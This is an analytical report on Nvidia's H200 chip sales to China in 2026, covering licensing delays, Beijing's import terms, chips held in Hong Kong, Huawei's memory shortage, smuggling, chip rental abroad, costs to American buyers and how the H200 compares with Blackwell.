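The day after Zakaria's count appeared, Nick Corvino published a companion article with the same title, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, that started from demand and also arrived at about 2.8 million. He estimated that Chinese AI services used the equivalent of about 237,000 H100s running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so the services would need about 431,000. He added 128,000 for training, for a minimum of about 558,000. He then divided by 20%, his guess at the share of all Chinese AI chips in use at any moment, to get 2.8 million.

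The agreement between the two counts is weaker support than it seems. Corvino's method gives 1.9 million if the 20% is changed to 30%, and 5.6 million if it is changed to 10%. The demand estimate is also shaky. A ChinaTalk reader noted that, according to the Chinese government, the country was processing 140 trillion tokens a day. The reader calculated that this would take 7.3 million H100-equivalents, about 30 times Corvino's estimate for all inference. The official total may include many tokens from small models that need little compute, but the gap is too wide for the demand estimate to confirm much.

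Both denominators also leave out differences in what the chips can do. The existing stock consists of A100s from 2020, H20s, smuggled chips and several kinds of Ascend, spread among many owners. Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data overseas. One of his readers replied that the delay shouldn't matter much for training and that China's restrictions on exporting user data were a bigger obstacle. Zakaria was also unsure how well smuggled chips would work in large clusters, since Nvidia doesn't service them.

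Corvino thought that Chinese labs needed their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, for training. Zakaria counts about 568,000 H100-equivalents of H800s and all smuggled chips combined. The full cap would add 157% to that total, compared with 31% to China's whole stock. For inference, the cap would add less than 31% to the whole stock, because counting by arithmetic speed undervalues the H20s that China already had.

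## How many H200s reached Chinese buyers

Nvidia sold roughly 90,000 to 120,000 H200s to China in 2026, between a tenth and a seventh of the 890,000 or so that CNAS thought the January rule allowed. The range is an estimate from revenue, since Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips it sells in each country. Some of those chips probably stayed in Hong Kong. American officials were slow to grant licences in the first months of the year, but after that the Chinese government was mainly responsible for keeping the number down.

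### Licences without deliveries

The Chinese and US governments both held up the sales at first. In mid-January, when Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, Chinese customs authorities were telling their agents that the chips were not allowed in. Beijing authorised 400,000 early in the year for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of the Chinese debate by Wang and Delach, two student analysts at Georgetown University. But the approval came with restrictions, and the companies did not turn it into purchase orders. Chinese officials were also considering a quota that would make companies buy domestic chips with every H200 order. The US State Department stalled the licences in early February by pressing for tighter conditions and carrying out a national security review.

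The US government granted a licence later that month. Nvidia said the licence covered "small amounts" of H200s for specific customers, and had earned nothing from it when the company published its annual report. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had still delivered nothing, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. From then on, something other than a lack of American licences must have delayed deliveries to those ten companies. They also needed permission for each purchase from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

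The American licences let each company buy up to 100,000 chips, according to the Financial Times, as relayed by Tom's Hardware. Ten companies buying the maximum would get a million chips, slightly more than CNAS's estimate of the overall cap. That is hard to reconcile with the "small amounts" in Nvidia's filings, so some licences were probably much smaller. The Commerce Department gave Congress its list of applications in confidence, so the total is not public.

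On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". He was counting both the mainland and Hong Kong, and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Because of the wait, Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge in the six months to late July for H200 inventory and purchase commitments it no longer expected to need. That is less than a tenth of its 2025 charge on the H20, probably because customers outside China will buy the H200, whereas Nvidia designed the H20 only for China.

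### Beijing's terms

Chinese policy had begun to change a few days before Kessler testified. The Information reported on 8 July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that each company would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not suffice. The H200s were for training, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than a quarter of the American cap.

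The first large deliveries followed within weeks. In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland. The Chinese government, not the US government, wanted companies to keep most of the chips they were licensed to buy outside the mainland, and Chinese regulators were directing buyers to Hong Kong. A company with a licence for 100,000 chips might therefore have 10,000 in its mainland data centres and no obvious place to put the rest.

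Tom's Hardware reported that Hong Kong could not power the H200s. Half a million of them, in eight-chip servers that each draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, would need up to about 640 megawatts before cooling and networking.

### What $2.4 billion bought

Sales rose sharply after July. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's August forecast for the quarter had assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China, Verdict reported. The sales made up only 2.2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue that quarter.

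Dividing the revenue by Nvidia's reported asking price of $27,000 per H200 gives a rough number of chips:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

That is a tenth of CNAS's estimate of the cap. In the previous quarter, Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue, or under $890 million, which would buy at most 33,000 H200s. Kessler's testimony, given twelve days before that quarter ended, suggests the real number was much lower. The upper estimate for the year, about 120,000, includes the full 33,000 but excludes anything Nvidia shipped between late October and its mid-November announcement that it had stopped.

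The calculation could be wrong in several ways:

- **Price.** At $25,000 per chip the quarter's revenue would equal 96,000 H200s, and at $30,000 it would equal 80,000. Nvidia may also have raised its price during the year. At $40,000 the number would be only 60,000.
- **Products.** Nvidia reported sales of Hopper "products", which could include server components as well as chips. They could also include H20s, which some Chinese customers had licences to buy. An H20 costs less than half as much as an H200, so the number of chips would then be higher but their arithmetic speed lower.
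- **Location.** A sale to a Chinese company doesn't show that the chip entered the mainland or that anyone has switched it on.

If customs officers valued the chips at their selling price, the US government collected $600 million from the 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of sales, compared with the $6.75 billion that IAPS calculated for 900,000 chips. Nvidia paid the tariff because it could not pass any of it on to its customers.

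### The chips in Hong Kong

About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, awaiting Beijing's approval to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report. The report doesn't identify their owner. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth $16.2 billion, almost seven times what Nvidia earned from licensed sales in the quarter, so Chinese companies can't have bought most of them directly from Nvidia under the licences. Nvidia probably still owned most of them, which would fit the Financial Times' August report that it was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

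The figure of 600,000 is less reliable than the revenue figure. It comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony. If exports to Hong Kong were trivial in mid-July, nearly all of these chips must have arrived in under four months, after going through the United States for inspection. That is possible, but it would be fast for a programme that had shipped almost nothing in its first six months.

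The reports give a rough idea of how many chips reached the mainland. One of Reuters' sources said that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If "several" means three to five, together they obtained 30,000 to 50,000, or a third to just over half of the quarter's estimated sales. Other buyers may have some of the remaining chips, and the rest may be in Hong Kong. Small quantities also reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes, but nobody has estimated how many.

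Chinese companies clearly wanted more H200s. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were offering eight-chip H200 servers for more than six million yuan (roughly $900,000), about three times the price a year earlier. This works out to more than $110,000 per chip, four times Nvidia's reported price. The comparison is loose because a server contains other expensive parts, but a markup this large would be hard to explain if buyers had lost interest.

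### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

On 17 November Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Kress was running the company at the time, as Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before and had not yet returned. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

The most obvious explanation is that Beijing had not approved enough imports to make further shipments worthwhile. NVIDIA wrote in its August filing that the Chinese government had restricted the sales, and that it had made only a fraction of the shipments its licences allowed. But the company had just sold $2.4 billion of chips under the same restrictions, so something else may have changed by November.

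Nvidia's own management may have contributed to the halt in shipments. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, described the new leadership as clearly more cautious about China. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia unveiled a board committee to oversee national security, export controls and trade risk, and new American export rules had come out the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". This evidence doesn't establish why the shipments stopped, but it makes a purely Chinese explanation less convincing.

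If Nvidia stopped because Beijing was withholding approval, a policy change there could restart the sales within weeks, but if Nvidia itself had become wary, it might refuse orders even with both governments' permission.

Kress said that Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter included no licensed Hopper sales. This is weak evidence that none would happen, because the company had also forecast none for the quarter in which it sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips. Huang was still defending the permitted sales in early December, but Nvidia does not appear to have resumed them by then.

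### Why Beijing held back

Chinese companies and many Chinese commentators agreed that the country was short of compute. Wang and Delach describe a "buy" camp that wanted H200s because slow training and limited inference capacity were delaying new models and their use across the economy. The newspaper Securities Times reported that chips like the H100 and H200 were still favoured for training-heavy work. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer quoted by Feng, thought Beijing might allow imports because domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

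The case for refusing the H200 drew on China's experience with the H20. Chinese companies had built systems around that chip before Washington cut off the supply. The state newspaper Economic Daily argued in December that temporarily loosening export controls could not restore trust, because buyers would still worry about the next interruption. China's internet regulator had also summoned Nvidia over alleged security vulnerabilities in the H20, which made it harder to present any Nvidia chip as safe for critical systems.

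Other objections concerned Chinese chipmakers, which would have to compete with the H200 for orders. People's Daily warned that Nvidia used its CUDA software to lock customers in, and argued that China had to build its own developer tools. American defenders of the sales hoped that Chinese customers would come to depend on Nvidia in this way, and Chinese commentators treated that prospect as a reason not to buy.

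The terms that emerged in July look like a compromise between these positions, though newspaper commentary doesn't show how officials reached their decisions. Companies could have H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and would use domestic processors for inference. Analysts quoted by Feng called this a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the training bottleneck for a while and give Chinese chipmakers time. Keeping most of the H200s in Hong Kong also reserved space in mainland data centres for domestic chips. Beijing was meanwhile subsidising its chip industry by as much as $70 billion, according to Wang and Delach.

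Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products despite the policy. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. The cards' combined list price was over $35 billion, almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter. But orders for the H20 and H200 had not reliably led to deliveries, and these may not either.

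### How the forecasts did

The table compares the main published volumes with the 89,000 chips estimated from Nvidia's October-quarter revenue. Using 120,000 instead would reduce each multiple by about a quarter.

| Source | H200s | What the number was | Multiple of 89,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, December 2025 | 3 million in 2026 | Assumption | 34 |
| McGuire, January 2026 | 1 million | Ceiling under the rule | 11 |
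| CNAS | 890,000, including some AMD chips | Ceiling under the rule | 10 |
| IFP, March 2026 | 817,000–1 million, including some AMD chips | Ceiling under the rule | 9–11 |
| Grunewald | 437,000–655,000 | Forecast of legal imports | 5–7 |

Only Grunewald's figure is a forecast in the ordinary sense. CNAS and the Institute for Progress calculated how many chips the rule permitted and what would follow if China bought them all, so low sales don't show that their calculations were wrong. But a reader who took "over twice domestic output" as a prediction for 2026 would have been badly misled. By CNAS's estimate of Chinese production, the H200s sold came to between 23% and 31% of a year's domestic output, not 228%. By ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute in Chinese hands, they added 3% to 4%.

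Some of the wording made it easy to miss that the Institute for Progress's multiple of about four and IAPS's increase of over 250% both depended on sales reaching the cap. McGuire's December conclusions depended on three million sales, which the January rule made impossible within weeks, before Beijing had any effect on the number.

The critics also had reasons to expect lower sales. The Institute for Progress argued that Beijing would protect Huawei's sales, which implies that China would import fewer H200s, but the institute did not account for this in its multiple for the cap. H20 sales under the August 2025 licences had also been tiny.

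Grunewald allowed for refusal, giving a 10% chance that almost no chips would arrive and a 70% chance that imports would reach the cap. That left 20% for everything in between, including sales of about a tenth of the cap. He clearly thought this outcome unlikely, though one result can't show that his odds were wrong. His 90% interval for all Chinese compute, which began at 150,000 B300-equivalents, fared better. Replacing his estimate of legal imports with 89,000 H200s, and keeping his other estimates, lowers his total from 320,000 B300-equivalents to between 154,000 and 167,000, just inside that interval.

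The people who expected a small volume were closer to the truth. Phillips-Robins thought a slow trickle was likely, and White House officials told Albergotti that the volume would be too low to matter. Phillips-Robins was right about the quantity but less accurate about the cause. He expected American officials to ration the chips through licences, and they did cause delays early in the year, but by the summer the US had licensed far more chips than China would allow in.

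This makes the low total a poor predictor of later years. Beijing could admit the chips in Hong Kong whenever its need for compute outweighed its worries about dependence, whereas a US limit can last as long as American officials want. If Reuters' count is right, those 600,000 H200s equal about a year and a half of Chinese chip production at the rate CNAS expected for 2026.

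## Whether the chips add to Chinese supply or displace other chips

A delivered H200 adds to Chinese compute only if its buyer would otherwise have gone without. The buyer might instead have ordered an Ascend from Huawei, paid a smuggler or rented a chip in Malaysia. The gain is then smaller than the delivery:

net gain = H200s delivered − other compute that Chinese companies give up because of them

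How many other chips the H200s displace depends on what limits each alternative. The critics' assumption that every H200 adds to China's supply holds for Huawei's Ascend chips only if Huawei sells all it can make. If Huawei makes fewer because customers prefer Nvidia's chips, some of the H200s only replace Ascends. The same reasoning applies to smuggled and rented chips.

### Memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish

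Huawei needs processor dies and stacks of HBM to make an Ascend chip. SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that the supply of dies no longer limited production. Huawei had nearly three million from TSMC, and SMIC could make millions more by using a modest share of its advanced production lines. But Chinese companies had made very little HBM.

Huawei was relying on a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of that month, and in between Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China. China's total came to about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. SemiAnalysis expected this foreign memory to run out around the end of 2025. Huawei would then depend on CXMT, China's main memory chip maker, which might produce two million stacks in 2026,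 enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. With unlimited memory, Huawei could have made over five million.

SemiAnalysis therefore expected a fall from 805,000 Ascends in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026. McGuire's December article for the Council on Foreign Relations cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but this is probably the 2026 forecast given for the wrong year. McGuire's deliberately generous case assumed 800,000 chips in 2025, which is about what SemiAnalysis expected.

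An imported H200 avoids the memory shortage because it comes with six stacks of HBM3e. McGuire points out that the United States bans exports of HBM3e to China when it is sold separately. The 890,000 chips that CNAS thought the cap allowed would carry 5.3 million stacks, more than two and a half times what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in the year. As long as Huawei's output is limited by memory rather than demand, those chips would add to China's supply without displacing Ascends.

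### What Huawei and CXMT managed in 2026

CXMT planned to begin mass production of HBM3, the generation before HBM3e, in 2026 and had reportedly sent HBM samples to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. It was already running late in January, when TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described Chinese HBM as still in early verification. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relayed a Korean report that CXMT had ordered only enough supplies for a sample run. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume on 25 November. CXMT probably fell short of even the two million stacks that SemiAnalysis had forecast.

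Huawei expected to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. If output had fallen from 805,000 chips to 300,000, as SemiAnalysis forecast, the average price would have had to more than quadruple to bring in $12 billion. It is much more likely that Huawei made more chips than forecast. The $12 billion is a projection from orders, and Huawei may not have delivered all of them, but deliveries would have to fall far short of orders for the forecast to be right.

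Huawei's Ascend 950 chips use two types of memory that it developed itself, and Downing reports that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming a source. The memory could come from a Chinese factory that Huawei would rather not identify, from old stock or from smugglers. The source matters for supply in later years, because a Chinese factory could expand production, whereas a stockpile would run out.

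Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that it could not meet demand even with this extra memory, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). This is the best available evidence that H200s did not reduce Huawei's output in 2026, because a company with more orders than chips can lose some orders to Nvidia and still sell everything it makes.

Huawei's memory shortage should ease by 2028, but the weakness of its chips will then hold it back more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives a 99-to-1 ratio in total compute, so if Huawei relied on Chinese memory, it would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. If it also smuggled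 in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, it would reach only 11%.

### Whether imports slow Huawei's growth

Even if imports don't reduce Chinese chip output this year, they could reduce it next year if Huawei has less money to invest. At the reported price of $27,000 each, the full cap of 890,000 H200s would cost Chinese companies $24 billion, twice what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026. Chinese companies have limited budgets. McGuire reported that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. If Chinese companies had spent $24 billion on Nvidia chips, Huawei might have struggled to find buyers once it could make more chips.

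But Huawei's expansion depends less on Ascend sales than this suggests. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, nearly as much as it earned from AI chips in the whole of 2025. Much of that money must therefore have come from its other businesses, investors or the state. A state investment fund put $2 billion into CXMT, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, raised $2.8 billion. SemiAnalysis concluded that imported chips would serve as a "buffer" until Chinese factories could meet demand, while the government kept expanding production.

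Chinese companies also use Nvidia and Huawei chips for somewhat different jobs. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that of 130 language models Chinese developers released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. Huawei's software caused so much trouble that Huawei had to send engineers to large customers to help them move their training code. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. SemiAnalysis says that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. A company that buys H200s for training is therefore giving up few Huawei Ascend chips that it would have been happy to use instead.

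Beijing's procurement rules reinforced this split by favouring H200s only for training, and Huawei kept most of the market. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the two quarters from late April to late October were at most $3.3 billion, against the $12 billion Huawei expected for the year. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in the autumn that Ascends were outselling Nvidia's chips in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

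Huawei did not slow its development plans either. In September it moved up the release of the training version of its Ascend 960 by three quarters. McGuire had used the original release date, late 2027, as the earliest Huawei would have a chip better than the H200.

China never allowed unlimited H200 sales, so we can't tell from this how they would have affected Huawei. But it does show that the strategy needs the Chinese government's cooperation, because American officials could license the chips but couldn't make Beijing let Nvidia compete for Huawei's customers. China's rules also made each H200 more likely to add to Chinese supply than to displace a Chinese chip, since Chinese officials meant to approve H200s only for work that Chinese chips did badly.

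McGuire and SemiAnalysis both underestimated how long Beijing would hold out. McGuire called China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, and SemiAnalysis predicted that Beijing would relent as soon as Huawei ran out of memory. The United States then offered the much better H200, and Huawei remained short of supply, but Beijing still let in only small numbers. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwells, but a desire to protect domestic chipmakers explains its behaviour at least as well.

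### Smuggled chips

Smugglers were already supplying some of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could not buy legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about three-quarters of the full H200 cap.

Epoch estimated the total twice, once from chips that left the legal supply chain and once from chips on sale in China:

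- **Diversion.** Court documents and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents that someone allegedly diverted or that went missing. Epoch discounted these for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled the result up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion. The median came to 530,000.
- **Resale.** Reporters had found dozens of Chinese dealers selling banned chips. Epoch multiplied a range for the number of dealers by a range for how many chips each sold in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling, and reached a median of 700,000.

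It then averaged the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to diversion because court cases contain specific quantities.

The estimate of smuggled chips depends most on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators catch. Epoch based this rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators catch an estimated 25% and 33% of cases, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Estimated total smuggling is eight times as large at a 10% detection rate as at 80%. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the allegedly smuggled chips. One involves Supermicro employees, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres held about 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed's missing chips may not be in China.

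Legal sales would shrink smuggling if buyers preferred a cheaper chip with a warranty. Some evidence comes from the American ban on the H20 from April to July 2025, when smugglers reportedly sold over $1 billion worth of AI chips in China. Demand for smuggled chips seems to have dropped when the ban ended, but Epoch doesn't know whether it recovered after Beijing kept the H20 out. The arrival of Blackwell chips also makes the comparison harder to interpret. The most sought-after smuggled chip in those months was the Blackwell B200, which is 15 times as fast as an H20 at 8-bit precision, so many buyers wanted a chip that the H20 couldn't replace.

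Epoch's figures for 2025 give a rough upper limit on how much smuggling H200 sales could displace. Smugglers brought in an estimated 280,000 chips that year, worth 480,000 H100-equivalents, and about half of the chips were Blackwells. If legal H200s had replaced only the older chips, China would have lost about 140,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled compute, and importing the full cap would still have added a net 750,000. If legal H200s had replaced all the smuggled chips, the net gain would have been 410,000, less than half the cap.

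A drop in smuggling can offset small sales more easily than large ones. Nvidia sold 90,000 to 120,000 H200s in 2026, fewer than the number of older chips that smugglers brought into China in 2025, so in principle the H200s could have replaced smuggled chips without adding to Chinese supply. Phillips-Robins expected something like this if sales stayed low.

Prices suggest that legal H200 sales did not displace smuggled chips, since unofficial H200 servers had tripled in price by October 2026. According to AsiaOne, dealers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server. That is over three times the price of an H200 server, but the Blackwell server is only 2.3 times as fast in 8-bit calculations if both hold eight chips. Buyers were paying extra for the newer chip, so H200s would not have taken all of the smugglers' customers even if Beijing had let them in freely. Unofficial H200s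 were also priced at about four times what Nvidia charged, so smugglers could have cut their prices a long way and still made money.

### Chips rented abroad

Until late 2026, American rules gave Chinese companies a legal alternative to buying chips. They could rent Nvidia's best chips in data centres outside China as long as they didn't own them. ByteDance could rent Blackwells from Oracle and Google, and SemiAnalysis reports that it trained its Seed models on an American company's cloud in the United States. Malaysia became a large market for Nvidia partly because of this trade. ChinaTalk counted 1.03 million H100-equivalents rented abroad, which is more than the whole H200 cap.

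Renting chips abroad is probably the closest substitute for the H200s that China let in. Beijing wanted those chips for training, which is the easiest work for a Chinese company to do abroad because China restricts sending large amounts of user data out of the country. A company with enough H200s at home might have let some of its foreign leases lapse. But it would have been giving up newer rented chips for older ones, and a company short of compute would rather have both.

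Even an equal exchange of rented chips for purchased ones would have changed China's position. SemiAnalysis notes that the United States can cut off access to a rented chip, and inspectors can check that the chip is still in its data centre. The United States loses both options once Nvidia sells a chip into China.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau moved to restrict chip rental with a rule that it said would stop companies from using remote computing to get round limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on 19 November and sets the limit at a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

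The limit is low enough that about 760 H200s or 220 B300s would reach it. The bureau counts the chips in linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading them across connected sites. The cluster that Oracle was building for ByteDance, at 250,000 B300-equivalents, would be more than a thousand times the limit. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

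How much compute China loses depends on how many licences the bureau grants, and the 90 days had not run out by early December. If the bureau refuses most licences, Chinese companies could lose more compute than the full H200 cap would have given them. They would then want H200s more, and each one they imported would be less likely to replace a chip they could have rented. The rule came out just as Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hoppers to China, so rented and imported chips became harder to get at the same time.

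### What the sales cost American buyers

Selling H200s to China can also leave American companies with fewer chips. In its March 2026 analysis, IFP distinguishes the H200s that Nvidia already had from those it would have to make.

Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and made another 250,000 by early March. If it had sold none of them, the 950,000 chips would have been enough to fill the cap under most estimates of its size. Exporting them leaves American companies with fewer chips only if one of those companies would have bought them at the price China paid.

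The evidence on that is mixed. Few companies were still buying new H200s, but those owned by cloud companies were fully in use, and the median rental price rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later. The reported price for Chinese buyers was $27,000, below the $30,000 to $34,000 that American sellers were asking online, but some large customers could reportedly get H200s for as little as $17,000. IFP thought the government would need Nvidia's private order and pricing data to settle the question.

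New H200s are a different case, because making them uses up scarce parts and factory time. IFP calculated the cost from the memory that each chip needs:

1. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3e, and a B200 uses eight stacks of the same kind.
2. The memory in 100,000 H200s would therefore equip 75,000 B200s (100,000 × 6 ÷ 8).
3. A B200 performs about 4,500 TFLOP/s at FP8, against 1,979 for an H200.
4. For each H200, the United States gives up 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 TFLOP/s and China gains 1,979, a ratio of 1.7.

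By this calculation, making 100,000 H200s for China costs American companies as much compute as 170,000 H200s would provide.

IFP presents these figures as the maximum trade-off. They assume that memory is the scarcest input, that suppliers can't make more, and that every B200 would have gone to an American customer. The table changes these assumptions one at a time. Foundries cut dies from silicon discs called wafers, and the wafer row assumes that a B200 uses twice as much wafer area as an H200 because it has two large processor dies instead of one.

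| Case | American loss per 100,000 H200s exported | American loss ÷ Chinese gain |
|---|---|---|
| From stock, no American buyer | none | 0 |
| From stock, Americans would have bought them all | 100,000 H200s | 1.0 |
| New production, memory scarcest, all B200s for Americans | 75,000 B200s | 1.7 |
| The same, but only 75% of the B200s for Americans | 56,000 B200s | 1.3 |
| New production, wafers scarcest, all B200s for Americans | 50,000 B200s | 1.1 |
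| New production, suppliers can make up half the memory | 37,500 B200s | 0.9 |

The 75% in the fourth row is IFP's estimate of the American share of the world's AI compute.

IFP's assumptions fitted early 2026 fairly well. HBM and TSMC's advanced wafers were already in short supply, and TSMC's packaging lines, which join processors to their memory, were full. The most direct evidence is that Nvidia reportedly moved manufacturing capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips for American customers, when Chinese approvals failed to arrive in early March. Later that month, Huang said Nvidia was restarting H200 production.

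The losses might not all have fallen on American AI companies. If Nvidia made H200s with capacity it had already reserved, it would make fewer Blackwell and Rubin chips. If it booked extra capacity at TSMC, it could displace chips for Google, Amazon or even Apple, and making fewer iPhones would not affect the AI race. Amkor, an American packaging company, was reportedly assembling most of the H200s for China, which somewhat reduced demand for TSMC's own packaging lines.

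The ratio of 1.7 should also become less accurate over time. Rubin chips use a newer type of memory, HBM4, so making H200s doesn't use up finished stacks that Rubin needs. The two chips still compete indirectly, because SK Hynix and Micron make the memory dies for both types of memory on the same production process. Samsung planned to expand its HBM capacity by nearly half by the end of 2026, mostly for HBM4, while SK Hynix and Micron were building factories that would not reach mass production before 2027. Until the suppliers have spare capacity, American customers can't recover the B200s they missed.

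Nvidia could have supplied all the H200s it sold to China in 2026 from the stock it reported in late 2025, but it made at least 250,000 more. If memory was the scarcest input, those chips used enough of it to make about 190,000 B200s. American customers lost that supply when Nvidia made the H200s, whether or not the chips ever reached China. Some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, so much of the compute that American customers gave up had not reached China's data centres.

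## How the H200 compares with newer chips and what that does to the American advantage

Trump defended the H200 decision by pointing out that American customers were already moving to Blackwell and would soon have Rubin. How much this protects the American lead depends on how much better the newer chips are. Nvidia has advertised the GB200, a Blackwell product, as 30 times faster than the H200 at inference. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress disputed that claim, concluding that Blackwell's advantage was about 1.7 times per dollar, and that for some work there was none.

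### Where the factor of 30 comes from

Nvidia's figure comes from a test that suits Blackwell very well. The chips ran a model of roughly GPT-4's size with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some parts of the model for each token, and they had to send each user's output quickly. The institute divides the result by three factors:

1. Nvidia ran the GB200 at 4 bits and the H200 at 8. The GB200 does 10,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits and 5,000 at 8, so using 8 bits for both chips halves the advantage.
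2. A fast connection called NVLink joins GB200s in groups of 72 but H200s only in groups of eight. In Nvidia's results, the H200's output fell from 24 tokens per second to 17 when the model spread beyond eight chips, from 11.5 to 8.5 beyond 16, and from 5.5 to 3 beyond 32. Together the three drops leave 29% of the output, a loss of 3.5 times.
3. H200s are cheaper, so a buyer can get more of them for the same money. The institute puts this factor at 2.5.

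30 ÷ (2 × 3.5 × 2.5) ≈ 1.7

The institute's price factor of 2.5 looks too large. In its own list of median cloud prices, an eight-chip B200 server rents for $35.40 and an eight-chip H200 server for $22.58, a ratio of 1.6. Using that ratio instead gives Blackwell a 2.7-fold advantage per dollar. The institute also cites an Nvidia benchmark in which a B200 outperformed an H200 by a factor of 4.3 at 8 bits without a large NVLink group. Per dollar, that advantage is 1.7 with the institute's price factor and 2.7 with the rental ratio. GB200s in 72-chip racks may cost more than B200s in ordinary servers, so the right price factor could be between 1.6 and 2.5.

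The networking factor depends on how the buyer connects the chips. In 2023 Nvidia marketed a system that joined 256 Hoppers through NVLink, but it no longer appears to sell it. The institute thinks Chinese engineers might be able to build larger groups themselves. It cites Google, which linked 16 A100s in 2020, as a precedent, though that is far fewer than the 72 chips linked in Nvidia's newer systems.

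Buyers can also avoid the networking penalty by accepting slow output. At four tokens per second per user, Nvidia's claimed advantage shrinks from 30 times to five, and the other two factors reduce it to one. This is why the institute says the two chips are near parity for many inference workloads. But industry experts told the institute that commercial services typically run at 70 to more than 200 tokens per second. Four per second is much too slow for a chatbot, though it is enough to generate synthetic training data overnight.

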